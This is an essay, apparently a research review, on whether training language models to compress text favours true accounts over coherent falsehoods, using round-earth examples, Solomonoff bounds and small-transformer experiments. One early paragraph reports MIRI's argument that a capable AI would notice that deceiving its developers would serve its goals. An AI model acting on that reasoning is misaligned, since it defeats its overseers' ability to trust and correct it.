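The idea that facts are connected is older than language models. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a man who lies about having been on a business trip. When someone asks what the trip was about, he has to invent a confidential client, and when they offer to thank his boss, he has to invent a reason why the boss is away. Physical objects are connected to other facts too, so a geologist might notice that a pebble can't have come from the beach its owner names.

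Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie will be discovered. He thinks a pebble implies the laws of physics but not the map of the continents. A penny on earth pulls on the moon, but far too weakly for anyone to work out from the moon which side the penny landed on. One reader replied that even the claim about physics goes too far, because gravity has so little effect inside a pebble that the same pebble could exist under a different law of gravity.

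In *Truth and Advantage* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea to an AI that has read only "flat-earther rants". The AI might believe them while its understanding is shallow, but as it learns more, it will come across the shadows in Alexandria and Syene from which Eratosthenes calculated the size of the earth. If its makers block one route to the truth, it will find another. MIRI argued more broadly that developers would struggle to stop a capable AI from noticing facts they wanted it to miss, including that deceiving them would help it reach its goals.

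Eratosthenes' measurement doesn't by itself show that the earth is round. At noon on midsummer's day the sun stood directly over Syene, while in Alexandria, about 800 km to the north, it was 7.2 degrees from overhead, which is a fiftieth of a circle. If the earth is round and the sun very distant, 800 km is therefore a fiftieth of the circumference, which comes to about 40,000 km. But a flat earth with a small sun about 6,300 km above Syene would produce the same two angles. Each account has one adjustable number, either the size of the earth or the height of the sun, and the angle at Alexandria is needed to set it, so only further measurements can test the account. In a town 5,000 km north of Syene, for example, the sun would be 45 degrees from overhead if the earth is round and 38 degrees if it is flat.

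*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the argument at greater length. It says that people's belief in a round earth results from general abilities, such as noticing anomalies and forming hypotheses to explain them, and isn't stored as one entry in a giant table. A scientist who forgot that the earth is round would therefore rediscover it. The supplement allows that someone could in principle build a mind that predicts well and still believes the earth is flat, but not with anything like today's methods.

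The shortest routes between any three cities always have lengths that fit some flat triangle, so the round-earth argument is wrong to count the distances between three cities as an anomaly. Revealing the earth's curve from distances alone requires at least four places, such as the North Pole and three towns spaced evenly around the equator. Each town is 10,000 km from the pole. On flat ground the towns would be about 17,300 km from one another, but the real distance is about 13,300 km.

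MIRI's note and the supplement both describe a system that investigates the world, and neither mentions bits. Pretraining, by contrast, only adjusts a network to predict existing text. The compression version of the argument, which has no single well-known author, compares the number of bits each account takes instead of relying on an investigator.

### A thousand cities

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a corpus gives the distance between every pair of 1,000 cities. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Distances on the earth's surface go up to about 20,000 km, and 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 values, so 12 bits per distance gives a precision of about 5 km. A plain table then takes

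499,500 × 12 ≈ 6.0 million bits

Anyone who knows where the cities are can calculate the distances instead. With 16 bits each for latitude and longitude, every city takes 32 bits. The great-circle formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere, is about sixty characters long, or roughly 500 bits. The total is

1,000 × 32 + 500 = 32,500 bits

which is about 184 times shorter than the table.

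A flat-earther could use the circular map with the North Pole at its centre and the South Pole stretched around its rim. Locating each city on it still takes 32 bits. Distances measured from the pole with a ruler are correct, but most others are too long. Sydney and Santiago are about 25,700 km apart on this map, but the real distance is about 11,300 km. A direct flight takes around 13 hours, and an aircraft would have to fly much faster than sound to cover the map's distance in that time. If correcting a distance takes 8 bits on average, correcting the distances for all the pairs adds about 4 million bits.

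| Description of the distances | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Table of all 499,500 distances | 5,994,000 |
| Flat map, straight lines and corrections | 4,030,000 |
| Flat map with the great-circle formula rewritten to fit it | 32,800 |
| Coordinates on a sphere and the great-circle formula | 32,500 |

The example assumes that the distances in the table come from the same rounded coordinates. If the table used exact positions instead, some calculated distances would round to the wrong 5 km step. Using 48 bits per city would remove nearly all these errors and bring the total to about 50,000 bits, still less than a hundredth of the table's size.

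The example also treats the earth as a perfect sphere, but it is slightly flattened at the poles. The spherical formula can be wrong by almost 40 km over a distance of 10,000 km. If describing these errors took 3 bits per pair, that would add about 1.5 million bits, while a formula for a flattened sphere is at most a few thousand bits longer. The round-earth argument is most convincing here, because compression favours the more accurate shape over the simpler one even though most people never notice the error.

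### How many facts it takes

The sphere is the shorter description only when the corpus contains enough distances. At 12 bits per distance, a table of 2,700 distances takes 32,400 bits, slightly less than the coordinates of 1,000 cities and the formula. If the corpus contains fewer distances than that, spread over all 1,000 cities, the table is shorter and using the sphere would not improve compression.

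Whether the sphere gives the shorter description depends on how closely the facts are connected. A complete table of the 78 distances between 13 cities takes 936 bits, while the sphere takes 32 × 13 + 500 = 916. If each city appears in only one distance, the sphere takes 64 bits to place each pair of cities and saves only the 12 bits for the distance between them, so its description is longer no matter how many pairs there are. With many cities, the formula's length adds little per city, and the break-even point is between five and six reported distances per city.

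The same coordinates can help compress facts on other subjects. Suppose the corpus gives the length of the day in each city on every date of the year. A table of these 365,000 numbers, rounded to about the nearest six minutes, takes 8 bits per entry, or 2.9 million bits. The length of the day depends on the date and the latitude, and the coordinates already include the latitude, so one more formula of a few hundred bits can replace the table. Time zones and seasons work the same way.

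This is why the breadth of the corpus matters. Someone who writes only about shipping could hold a false belief about the length of the day without making a mistake readers would notice. A model of the whole corpus has to predict text about shipping, astronomy, farming and air travel, and one set of coordinates helps with all of them. But if nothing else depends on a subject, a false belief about it takes as few bits to encode as a true one.

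### The same predictions in other words

The table shows that a flat-earth theory can be almost as short as a round-earth one. In a 2018 blog post, the programmer Bartosz Milewski imagines explorers whose government or religion forbids them to consider that the earth is curved. As they travel farther, they find that their distances are wrong. They explain this by saying that measuring rods stretch when laid east to west, and stretch more the farther they are from the North Pole.

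On the circular map, the rods would have to stretch by a factor of

(r/R) / sin(r/R)

where r is the distance from the North Pole and R is the number that other people call the radius of the earth. The factor is close to 1 near the pole and 1.57 at the equator. It becomes infinite at the rim of the map, so any two points on the rim are zero distance apart, as they should be if the rim is really a single point, the South Pole. When the explorers go up in a balloon or dig downwards, they add similar rules for height and depth. Every distance comes out right.

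Milewski explains that the explorers have reinvented spherical coordinates. In the example with 1,000 cities, their theory might take 300 bits more than the ordinary one, because it has to convert positions on the map and state the rule about rods. That is 0.005% of the nearly 6 million bits that either theory saves compared with the table. Almost all the saving comes from predicting the distances correctly, and very little from calling the earth round.

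Those 300 bits still seem to matter a lot in Solomonoff's method, which gives a theory 2^300 (about 10^90) times as much weight if its program is 300 bits shorter. But which program is shorter depends on the programming language. A built-in command for distance on a sphere would shorten the ordinary theory, while one for distance with stretching rods would shorten the explorers' theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that Occam's razor is too vague to use until someone defines "simplest". A participant in the online forum thread *How To Nuke Large Language Model Bias?* likewise objects to treating the simplest theory as the true one, asking how anyone is to determine which is simplest.

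The choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant, so enough data will outweigh it when theories make different predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a man walking past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next could be 4, or it could be 5 if the street uses prime numbers (counting 1 as a prime). A language could make either rule shorter, but the man can rule one out by looking at the next house. Suppose a language makes the flat map with straight lines 300 bits shorter to describe than the sphere. Each pair of cities adds 8 bits of corrections to the flat map, so the sphere gives the shorter total after 38 pairs.

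More data doesn't help with the stretching rods, because both theories make the same predictions. The difference between their description lengths never changes, and which theory is shorter depends only on the language they are written in. For a neural network, the counterpart of that language is its architecture and the way training adjusts it, and neither has any obvious link to the truth about measuring rods.

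Milewski concludes that Occam's razor describes the limits of human minds rather than anything about nature. His example shows only that simplicity can't settle a dispute between theories that agree about every observation. A sphere fitted to part of the table also predicts the remaining distances, which people can check. A defender of the round-earth argument can also say that the explorers' theory has all the geometry of a round earth and differs only in vocabulary. That defence is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. Compression favours a description with the right structure, and many different descriptions can share that structure.

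### Two kinds of speaker

So far the corpus has contained only correct distances. Suppose instead that it has a million sentences about the shape of the earth, and 1% of them say it is flat. If nothing reveals which sentences these are, the compressor has to mark them. A flat-earth sentence takes log2(100), or 6.64 bits, to mark, and a round-earth sentence takes log2(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits. The total is

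10,000 × 6.64 + 990,000 × 0.0145 ≈ 81,000 bits

Now suppose that every flat-earth sentence appears under the heading "Flat Earth Society newsletter". The compressor has to encode the heading anyway, because it is part of the text, and it then needs almost no extra bits to predict which claims will follow. It saves the 81,000 bits by learning which sources make which claims.

The compressor often doesn't need a heading, because most writers are consistent. Suppose the million sentences come from 50,000 documents of 20 sentences each, and in 1% of the documents every sentence expresses the flat-earth view. The compressor can then mark each document instead of each sentence, which takes about 4,000 bits.

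One sentence can be enough to identify the writer. Say that a flat-earther writes "the earth is flat" with a probability of 0.9 at some point in a document, and other people do so with a probability of 0.001. Before that point the chance that the writer is a flat-earther is 1%. Afterwards it is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

so the claim itself acts as a source label for the rest of the document.

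Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one way a network could come to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. Working out which kind it has just read helps the model predict what comes next. A compressor can therefore save bits by representing the distinction, but this doesn't favour the true statements, because recognising a run of false ones saves bits in the same way.

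False statements take up less space when they follow a rule. Suppose flat-earthers report 5,000 wrong distances. If they made up each one separately, the compressor has to store them at 12 bits each, or 60,000 bits. If they all measured straight lines on the circular map, it can reuse the coordinates it already has and add the rule for straight lines, which takes perhaps 300 bits, about a two-hundredth as many.

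The shortest description of this corpus therefore has one set of coordinates, two formulas for distance and a way to tell which formula a writer will use. Removing the flat-earth formula would make the description longer. The third step of the argument, that a false account requires extra bits, holds for predicting the world but not for predicting what believers write, where the false account reduces the number of bits needed.

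The round-earth formula still helps to predict a wider range of text than the flat-earth formula. A flat-earther who flies from Sydney to Santiago arrives after about 13 hours and may well write about it. The round-earth formula helps to predict that sentence, even though the writer would reject the formula. The earth's shape affects what all sorts of people write when they report times, places and journeys, while flat-earth theory affects only what its believers write when they apply it. This difference would remain even if 99% of writers believed in a flat earth, as long as they kept travelling and reporting what happened.

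### What Solomonoff's bound guarantees

The strongest mathematical support for a link between short descriptions and truth is a theorem about Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, restate it. Suppose a process μ generates a sequence, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. At each position, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true probability for each possible next symbol, square the differences and add them up. The expected total over the whole sequence, however long, is at most

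ln 2 × K(μ)

The proof uses the fact that Solomonoff's predictor averages over all computable processes. Its code for the sequence is therefore at most K(μ) bits longer than the code from μ itself. A general inequality then limits the total squared error to ln 2 (about 0.69) times the expected number of extra bits.

For a process with a program of 32,500 bits, the total error could not exceed about 22,500. Over a billion predictions, the average error would be at most about 0.00002. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999), Marcus Hutter calls this the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity. The predictions converge to those of someone who knew the true probabilities from the start.

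The true probabilities in the theorem are those of the process that produced the sequence. If the sequence is a corpus, that process includes the earth, but also the authors, their mistakes and jokes, and whatever determines what gets published. A predictor that had fully converged on those probabilities would still predict flat-earth claims under flat-earth headings.

The theorem covers only the probabilities of the text, so any two programs that give the same probabilities satisfy it equally well, whether or not they simulate the earth. A program that generates what people write may well have to simulate the world they write about, as the defender of claim C expects, but the theorem doesn't show this.

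The theorem also does not apply to the shortest program on its own. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studied a predictor that uses only the shortest description. Its predictions converge to the right ones if the process is deterministic, but not in general if the process involves chance. Human writing is unpredictable enough that for most purposes it counts as a process involving chance, so the best-known guarantee for compression does not extend to claim C as people usually state it, in terms of the single shortest description.

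Li and Teng examine what happens when a predictor only approximates the ideal average. Let η be the number of extra bits in its expected code length compared with the ideal. In the worst case, its total error in an environment μ can be of the order of

K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ)

The second term grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. To see why, suppose that in a context that comes up once in a million sequences, the model predicts the next 1,000 binary symbols no better than a coin toss. This adds at most 1,000 bits to one sequence in a million, or 0.001 bits per sequence on average, which barely affects the loss. But someone who always works in that context will get useless predictions.

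When environments are weighted by how often they occur in training, the average extra error is only of the order of η. Li and Teng think this helps to explain why models can score well on broad tests and fail on rare problems. If a new setting makes some tasks up to C times more common than in training, the error is at most of the order of log C + Cη.

A low average loss is therefore reassuring about matters that come up often in the corpus, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. A model could have an excellent loss and still be wrong about the consequences of a round earth in situations that people seldom describe.

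### Brette's objection

Brette argues that contradictory text produces contradictory answers, and that more text, a larger model or careful selection of the text can't solve the problem. Training only on academic textbooks wouldn't work, in his view, because it assumes that science simply accumulates true statements, an idea that Kuhn, Lakatos, Quine and other philosophers have discredited. No scientific corpus is consistent, because rival theories exist side by side, new theories contradict the ones they replace, and researchers disagree about what the facts mean.

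The calculation with a million sentences supports much of this. The best compressor gives different answers depending on the cue, because different writers give different answers.

The model may still have a consistent account of the world while also representing how different speakers describe it. A historian can explain the movements of the planets as a medieval astronomer would have, without believing that the sun goes round the earth. Language models can do something similar. According to the forum post *Can a Language Model Discover Heliocentrism*, one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced a coherent earth-centred explanation in old-fashioned language before the post's author had trained it on any historical texts. *There is a globe in your LLM* reports that one can recover the positions of landmarks on a globe from the internal activity of Llama 2.

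The reply has a weakness. In the cities example, round-earthers and flat-earthers share the coordinates, which make up nearly all of the description, and disagree about a formula of a few hundred bits. The compressor saves many bits by storing the coordinates once, but it saves none by labelling one formula as real and the other as a belief, because a description that gives both formulas equal status predicts the text just as well. Such a label shortens the description only if it helps predict something, such as the arrival times of flat-earthers' flights.

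Brette also says that combining two confident statements produces a confident contradiction rather than doubt. This is true of any single answer. If 98% of writers in some context say "round" and 2% say "flat", a model that picks its words with those probabilities will usually sound like a confident round-earther and occasionally like a confident flat-earther. Someone who can see the probabilities, though, will know how divided the writers were. The probabilities measure how often people make a claim, not how likely it is to be true.

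His point about science is harder to answer. When two groups of researchers disagree, both write competently and cite evidence, so there is no marker like a newsletter heading to show which group is reliable. If their papers contain enough measurements and one theory predicts them better, an ideal compressor would use that theory to encode both groups' measurements, even in papers that defend the other theory. It might even find a theory that neither group had thought of. If the measurements don't favour either side, the shortest description includes the debate but doesn't show which side is right.

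### What the argument establishes

If one account is x bits longer than its rival but saves s bits on each relevant statement, it gives the shorter total description once the corpus has more than x/s such statements. Suppose that one token in a million depends on the earth's shape in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and that knowing the shape saves one bit on each. The saving is 15 million bits, while the formula takes a few hundred. An ideal compressor of human writing would therefore contain the geometry of a round earth in some form, along with the beliefs of people who deny it.

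The arithmetic does not guarantee that the true account will win if the corpus lacks the statements on which it would do better. The writer Kevin Kelly overlooks this condition in *AIs Want to Be Honest*. He argues that true facts support one another in a single coherent system, and that language models tend towards truth because they map that system, a tendency he describes as a pull towards consensus. A reader answered that many coherent systems in history turned out to be wrong, such as the belief that the sun and planets circle the earth.

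That belief shows how the outcome depends on what people have been able to record. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so it could never look full. Nobody could see the phases of Venus without a telescope, and Galileo first observed them in 1610. A corpus that ended in 1600 would have contained many positions of Venus in the sky, which Ptolemy's system predicted fairly well, but no descriptions of its phases, which the system would have needed extra bits to encode.

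## Training experiments with contradictory text

Researchers can test the round-earth argument by writing their own training corpus, which lets them control how many false statements it contains and whether those statements follow a rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) did this with mathematics, training small transformers from scratch on correct and incorrect worked solutions in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov withdrew part of the original claims in the current version.

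In the first version, half of the solutions were correct. The other half contained either random errors or coherent ones, which followed a false rule such as a × b = a × (b − 1). After training, Krestnikov compared the probabilities the network gave to a correct and a wrong solution for each of about 5,000 new problems. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the correct solution had the higher probability.

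Pair accuracy against random errors was 83.1% for a network with 3.5 million weights and 89.1% for one with 86 million. Against coherent errors, it was 47.2% and 51.4%, close to chance. Krestnikov concluded that compression favours consistency rather than truth, since a single false rule is as short as the true one.

The word "consistency" does not describe one result in the first version well. In another corpus, the false rules contradicted each other, making sums too high by one and differences too low by two. Pair accuracy was 49%, about the same as with the coherent errors. With both kinds of error, each problem has only one wrong answer, which a network can learn to predict.

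### Why pairwise comparisons mislead

Suppose a network only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus and has no bias toward truth. Half of the solutions to some type of problem are correct, and the errors take N equally common forms. The network gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. If N is 10, each error gets 0.05, so the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error. Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is then 100%, even though the network gives half of its probability to errors.

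Two forms of error are enough to produce this, because the correct answer then has a frequency of 0.5 and each error has a frequency of 0.25. This accounts for what looked like the most revealing result in the early versions. Krestnikov had trained networks on errors from several false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy was 46.6% with one rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. The explanation at the time was that the random choice between rules made the false system harder to compress. But the score of a network that only copies frequencies also rises, from 50% to 100%, when a second rule is added. The current version reports this experiment as a negative control, not as evidence about what causes the preference.

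The same flaw affects the claim that models favor correct solutions even when errors are nine times as common. In the first version, pair accuracy was still 67% when only a tenth of the solutions were correct. But if the errors take ten equally common forms, each form has a probability of 0.09, so the correct solution is still the most probable single answer at 0.10.

Pair accuracy measures something of practical importance. In the example with ten errors, a chatbot that always gave its most probable answer would be right every time, because the correct answer has half the probability and the errors share the other half. Krestnikov had networks write out solutions by choosing the most likely token at each step. At 86 million weights, networks trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.6%. Part of that gap may come from random errors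 dividing probability among themselves. Scattered falsehoods are therefore at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage can arise without any preference for short explanations.

### The corrected measure

The current version adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors and asks what share the correct solution has of the total:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

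For the network that copies frequencies, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, however many forms the errors take. A share above 50% means a network gives the truth more weight than its frequency warrants.

The main corpus now contains every problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors are random, a network with 86 million weights has a pair accuracy of 87.4% but a share of only 59.0%. For smaller networks, Krestnikov gives the gap between the two measures, which can be used to estimate the share.

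| Weights | Pair accuracy | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65% | about 12% |
| 12 million | 75% | about 22% |
| 26 million | 81% | about 36% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

A network that could not tell the solutions apart would give each the same probability. With one correct solution and eight errors, the correct one would have a share of 1/9, or 11%, which is close to the smallest network's figure. The low shares of the small networks therefore don't mean they favour falsehood, and the measure tends to understate the truth's advantage. Krestnikov claims a preference for the truth only at 86 million weights, where it appears on two corpora.

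Further evidence comes from corpora with more errors. When each correct solution competes with two random errors, copying frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 33.3%, but its actual share was 44.9%. With four errors, the figures are 20% and 36.1%. Differences in solution length inflate the 36.1% figure somewhat, but among problems where the lengths match, the share was 31.4%, still well above 20%. These figures come from only two training runs for each corpus.

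A modest preference remains after the correction, but it is hard to attribute to compression itself. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the corpus, which in the main corpus means a share of 50%. A network at 59% uses extra bits because it assigns too little probability to the errors. The preference comes from what was easy for this network to learn during its training, and a better compressor of the same text would have less of it.

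With coherent errors, each problem has only one wrong solution, so splitting can't occur and the early results still hold. The correct solution's share is between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on network size. It falls short of 50% largely because the false rules often drop a term, which makes the wrong solutions 0.58 tokens shorter on average. A real network loses a little probability at every token to text that belongs to neither solution, so longer solutions lose more. A perfect predictor would give the two complete solutions equal probability despite the difference in length. Among problems whose two solutions are the same length, the share is 46.7% to 49.3%.

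### Predictability and description length

The first version explained its results by description length. On that account, the true system's advantage should grow with the number of bits needed to state the false one. To test this, Krestnikov built a series of corpora whose errors took more and more bits to describe. The correct solution's share should have risen steadily across the series, but it stayed flat. The first corpus was an exception, so the very simplest false systems may be a special case.

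A rougher test used gzip to measure how compressible the solutions were in nine conditions. Pair accuracy tended to be higher where the solutions were less compressible, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but with nine data points the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. The faults of pair accuracy as a measure also affect this result.

Another experiment varied whether a network could predict the error. When several false rules are in use, something has to select the one that applies to each problem. The selector was random in the early experiments, but in this one the network could learn it and so predict each wrong answer. The correct solution's share fell when the network could learn the selector. Krestnikov repeated the test with networks of up to 3.08 billion weights, although the largest processed less than half of their training text.

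The meaning of this result is unsettled. The corpora with learnable and random selectors also differed in other ways, so the selector may not be the whole cause. The test also produced shares below 50%, and Krestnikov could not establish why. If false answers had only become as predictable as true ones, the share should have been about 50%, so something else must have affected the result. The current version of the paper offers compression only as one interpretation.

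Together, the experiments show that the result depended on how predictable the errors were, not on their description length. A false system made up of a thousand arbitrary exceptions takes many bits to describe, but a network that has memorised them can predict each wrong answer. Choosing between two short false rules by coin toss takes very few bits to describe, but the toss adds one bit of uncertainty to every wrong solution, and no amount of training removes it.

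In the notation of minimum description length, the thousand exceptions add to L(M), the length of the model, and the coin tosses add to L(D|M), the length of the data given the model. Only L(D|M) counts towards the training loss. If gradient descent itself strongly favoured short descriptions, the effect should have appeared in the ladder, at least in networks of this size. For the round-earth argument, this means that training penalizes a flat-earth account patched with exceptions where the patches fail to predict the next report, not merely because they are long.

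### Majorities and checks

When the errors are coherent, the network usually gives the higher probability to the more frequent kind of solution. If 60% of the solutions follow the false rule, the false solution gets the higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rises to 85% of pairs at 70% false solutions and 90% at 80%. Each problem here has only one false solution, so these comparisons are fair. However, they don't measure how much probability the false solution gets. A network that reproduced the 60/40 split perfectly would give the false solution the higher probability in every pair.

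Outside mathematics, observations contradict false theories. Krestnikov tried to reproduce this in the first version by adding observations to the text. Under the false rule, 10 × 5 is 40, but the text then reports that someone counted 50 items. Even when half of the problems had such observations, pair accuracy on problems without them stayed at about 49%. The false rule's answer is always too low by the first number, so the network can learn the size of the discrepancy as one more rule. Milewski's explorers did the same when they explained their wrong distances by saying that rods stretch.

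It did not help either to give the false theory a different excuse for each failure, such as "5 is prime, so we add the base once more". Networks trained on these excuses had a pair accuracy of 48.2% on bare problems, and networks trained on a false theory with one standard correction had 49.7%. The networks may have learned to handle the excuses where they occurred, but what they learned did not carry over to the bare problems.

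A different kind of check did work, in chained problems where the solution goes on to undo or verify its own result. Under the false rule, 7 × 5 is 28, and dividing 28 by 5 gives 5.6 instead of 7. This discrepancy of 1.4 changes from problem to problem, whereas a correct solution leaves no discrepancy. Pair accuracy on these chains was 70.9% in the smallest network, and 44.3% when Krestnikov removed the verification step.

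The effect depended on how clearly the check exposed the error. Pair accuracy was 96% when the check undid the arithmetic, but 35% for tangent lines, where the check involves an approximation with its own error.

An ideal compressor could calculate the 1.4 from the problem and the false rule, so it would need almost no extra bits for that number. The check works because a small network can't do the calculation. A more capable network might learn to do it, and the truth would then lose this advantage. Pair accuracy did fall as the networks grew, to 64.2% at 12 million weights and 60.5% at 86 million. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the drop because he did not measure the share for these problems.

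### Inferring who is truthful

Krestnikov's problems appear without any context showing who solved them, whereas ordinary text often contains source labels. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models group speakers who share features into personas, some more truthful than others. A model that recognises a speaker's persona can then predict how truthful that speaker is likely to be on topics where it has never seen them. The shared features may be stylistic, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia or the casual tone of a social media post.

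Ravfogel and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) asked whether a model could do this without stylistic clues, using only the tendency of true statements to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones.

They looked for this tendency in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The evidence is indirect because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a truthful report that a bank did not collapse can count as a "false" mention.

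Their artificial corpus consists of sequences with four parts: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. Someone who knows which kind of sequence it is can predict the last item better, and with many possible attributes the average saving is

−ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2(1 − ρ) bits

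Distinguishing true sequences from false ones saves the most, an average of 1 bit per sequence, when half of the sequences are true. If 99% are true, it saves 0.081 bits. In that case, with 512 attributes, a model that has identified a sequence as false spreads its probability evenly and needs 9 bits to encode the last item. A model that hasn't identified it as false needs about 15.6 bits, because it has put nearly all its probability on the correct attribute. False sequences are rare, so the average saving is small, but gradient descent can still lower the loss by separating true from false.

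The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer, and they could work out how it does this. The network represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers, and adds the vectors for the first subject and attribute together. Training arranges the weights so that "France" contributes "Paris" minus "France", and "Paris" contributes "France" minus "Paris". In a true sequence these contributions cancel. If the sequence says "France, Rome", they leave a remainder:

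(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

The next step, normalisation, rescales the total to a fixed length. After a true statement, the total is almost entirely the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and the network becomes confident. After a false statement, the rest of the total takes up much of the length, so the prediction is weaker. The researchers prove that in this network a flat boundary can separate true from false statements after normalisation but not without it.

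When all of the weights were trained and 99% of sequences were true, the network learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and came to predict them with near certainty, even after a false statement. True and false sequences separated inside the network only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and did so quite abruptly. At about the same time, the probability it gave to the correct attribute after a false statement began to fall. This order makes sense because a network can't detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned that "Paris" is the correct attribute.

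The separation took longer to appear when 99.9% of the sequences were true, and it did not appear in the fully trained network when all of them were. Representing the difference between true and false sequences would not improve the predictions of a model trained only on accurate text. Slightly larger transformers trained on simple English sentences about facts went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the correct language was 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones, a difference of about 2.2 bits. They then computed the vector from the model's average internal state on false sentences to its average state on true ones, and added it to the model's internal activity. This tended to raise the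 probability of the correct answer even after false sentences.

The hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but a simpler explanation is possible. The model may only have picked up a pattern in its prompt, that the language named is the wrong one, without inferring anything about how truthful the speaker is in general. The researchers regard the one-layer network as a proof of concept and think a large model is unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism.

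"True" also has a narrow meaning in the artificial corpus, where it refers to the attribute that usually appears with a subject. The errors are random, so no false attribute appears nearly as often as the correct one. If most sequences had paired France with Rome, the same circuit would have treated "Paris" as the error. The circuit detects departures from what the network has memorised, and these match falsehoods only if the most common version of each fact is true.

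### From artificial text to ordinary text

An artificial corpus lets a researcher change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Krestnikov's correction depended on such a corpus, because the correction required adding up the probabilities of all the errors, which nobody can list for ordinary text.

Krestnikov ran into this problem with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one corpus, a program replaced names at random. In another, it replaced them consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Pair accuracy was 70% to 71% against random replacements and 46% to 49% against consistent ones. The result for random replacements can't be interpreted, because there are so many possible replacements that a model that only copied frequencies would score near 100%. The result for consistent replacements is sound because each paragraph has only one false version.

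An attempt to calculate the share for paragraphs with a single name also failed. Each paragraph had an average of 2,764 false versions, whose tiny probabilities added up to more than the probability of the right one. Even a network trained on the unaltered text had a share between 1.7% and 5.6%, when it should have been close to 100%.

The finding about coherent errors therefore has broader support than the finding about random ones. It also held in a billion-weight network trained mostly on educational web pages, with contradictory mathematics making up 8% of the text. Pair accuracy against coherent errors was 46.7%, though this result comes from a single run.

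The round-earth argument relies on one fact helping to predict text on many subjects, but neither set of experiments contains much of this kind of connection. The facts in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpora do not imply one another, and even Krestnikov's chained problems have only one check each. Krestnikov came closest when he added correct problems of other kinds to a corpus with coherent errors. When the added problems made up a quarter of the text, pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56%, but it dropped again when they made up half. A fuller test would need a corpus with a false cosmology, in which the same error affects navigation, astronomy and the calendar.

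## Experiments and observations on coherent falsehood

Earth-centred astronomy is a historical example of such a cosmology. Until Copernicus published his theory in 1543, nearly all European astronomers placed a motionless earth at the centre of the universe. Earth-centred astronomy is a harder case for the round-earth argument than the flat earth is, because it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well.

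Seen from the earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves backwards for a couple of months and then continues. In the second century, Ptolemy explained this with a model in which Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around the earth on a larger circle, the deferent.

The scheme works because the line of sight from the earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows:

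earth to Mars = (earth to sun) + (sun to Mars)

If both orbits are circles, each arrow turns at a steady rate, and one can add them in either order. Starting with the longer arrow gives a deferent with an epicycle on it. Mars's orbit is about 1.52 times as wide as the earth's, so the epicycle should be 1/1.52, or 0.66, times the size of the deferent. Ptolemy used 39.5 for the epicycle and 60 for the deferent, which is also a ratio of 0.66. The real orbits are ellipses, so both systems needed further corrections, and Copernicus's tables were not much more accurate than Ptolemy's.

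Copernicus's system is only slightly shorter than Ptolemy's. For each of the five known planets, one of Ptolemy's two circles repeats the yearly motion of the sun, which Copernicus has to state only once. If the speed and starting point of that motion take 20 bits each, the five repetitions take 200 bits. More planetary positions would hardly change the difference, because both systems leave errors of about the same size to encode. The training loss doesn't include the 200 bits, so training on text from within the Ptolemaic tradition would do little to move a network away from it. Krestnikov's networks likewise had almost no preference between a correct rule and a single consistent false one.

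### Training on astronomy from before Copernicus

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, asked whether a model whose only astronomy was earth-centred would ever write that the earth moves. The first experiment used a network with 110 million weights and about 30 million tokens of text. It first learned English from 2,851 documents in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. De Bernardis left out works on astronomy and science, then used a keyword filter to remove passages about Copernicus, Galileo or the earth's orbit.

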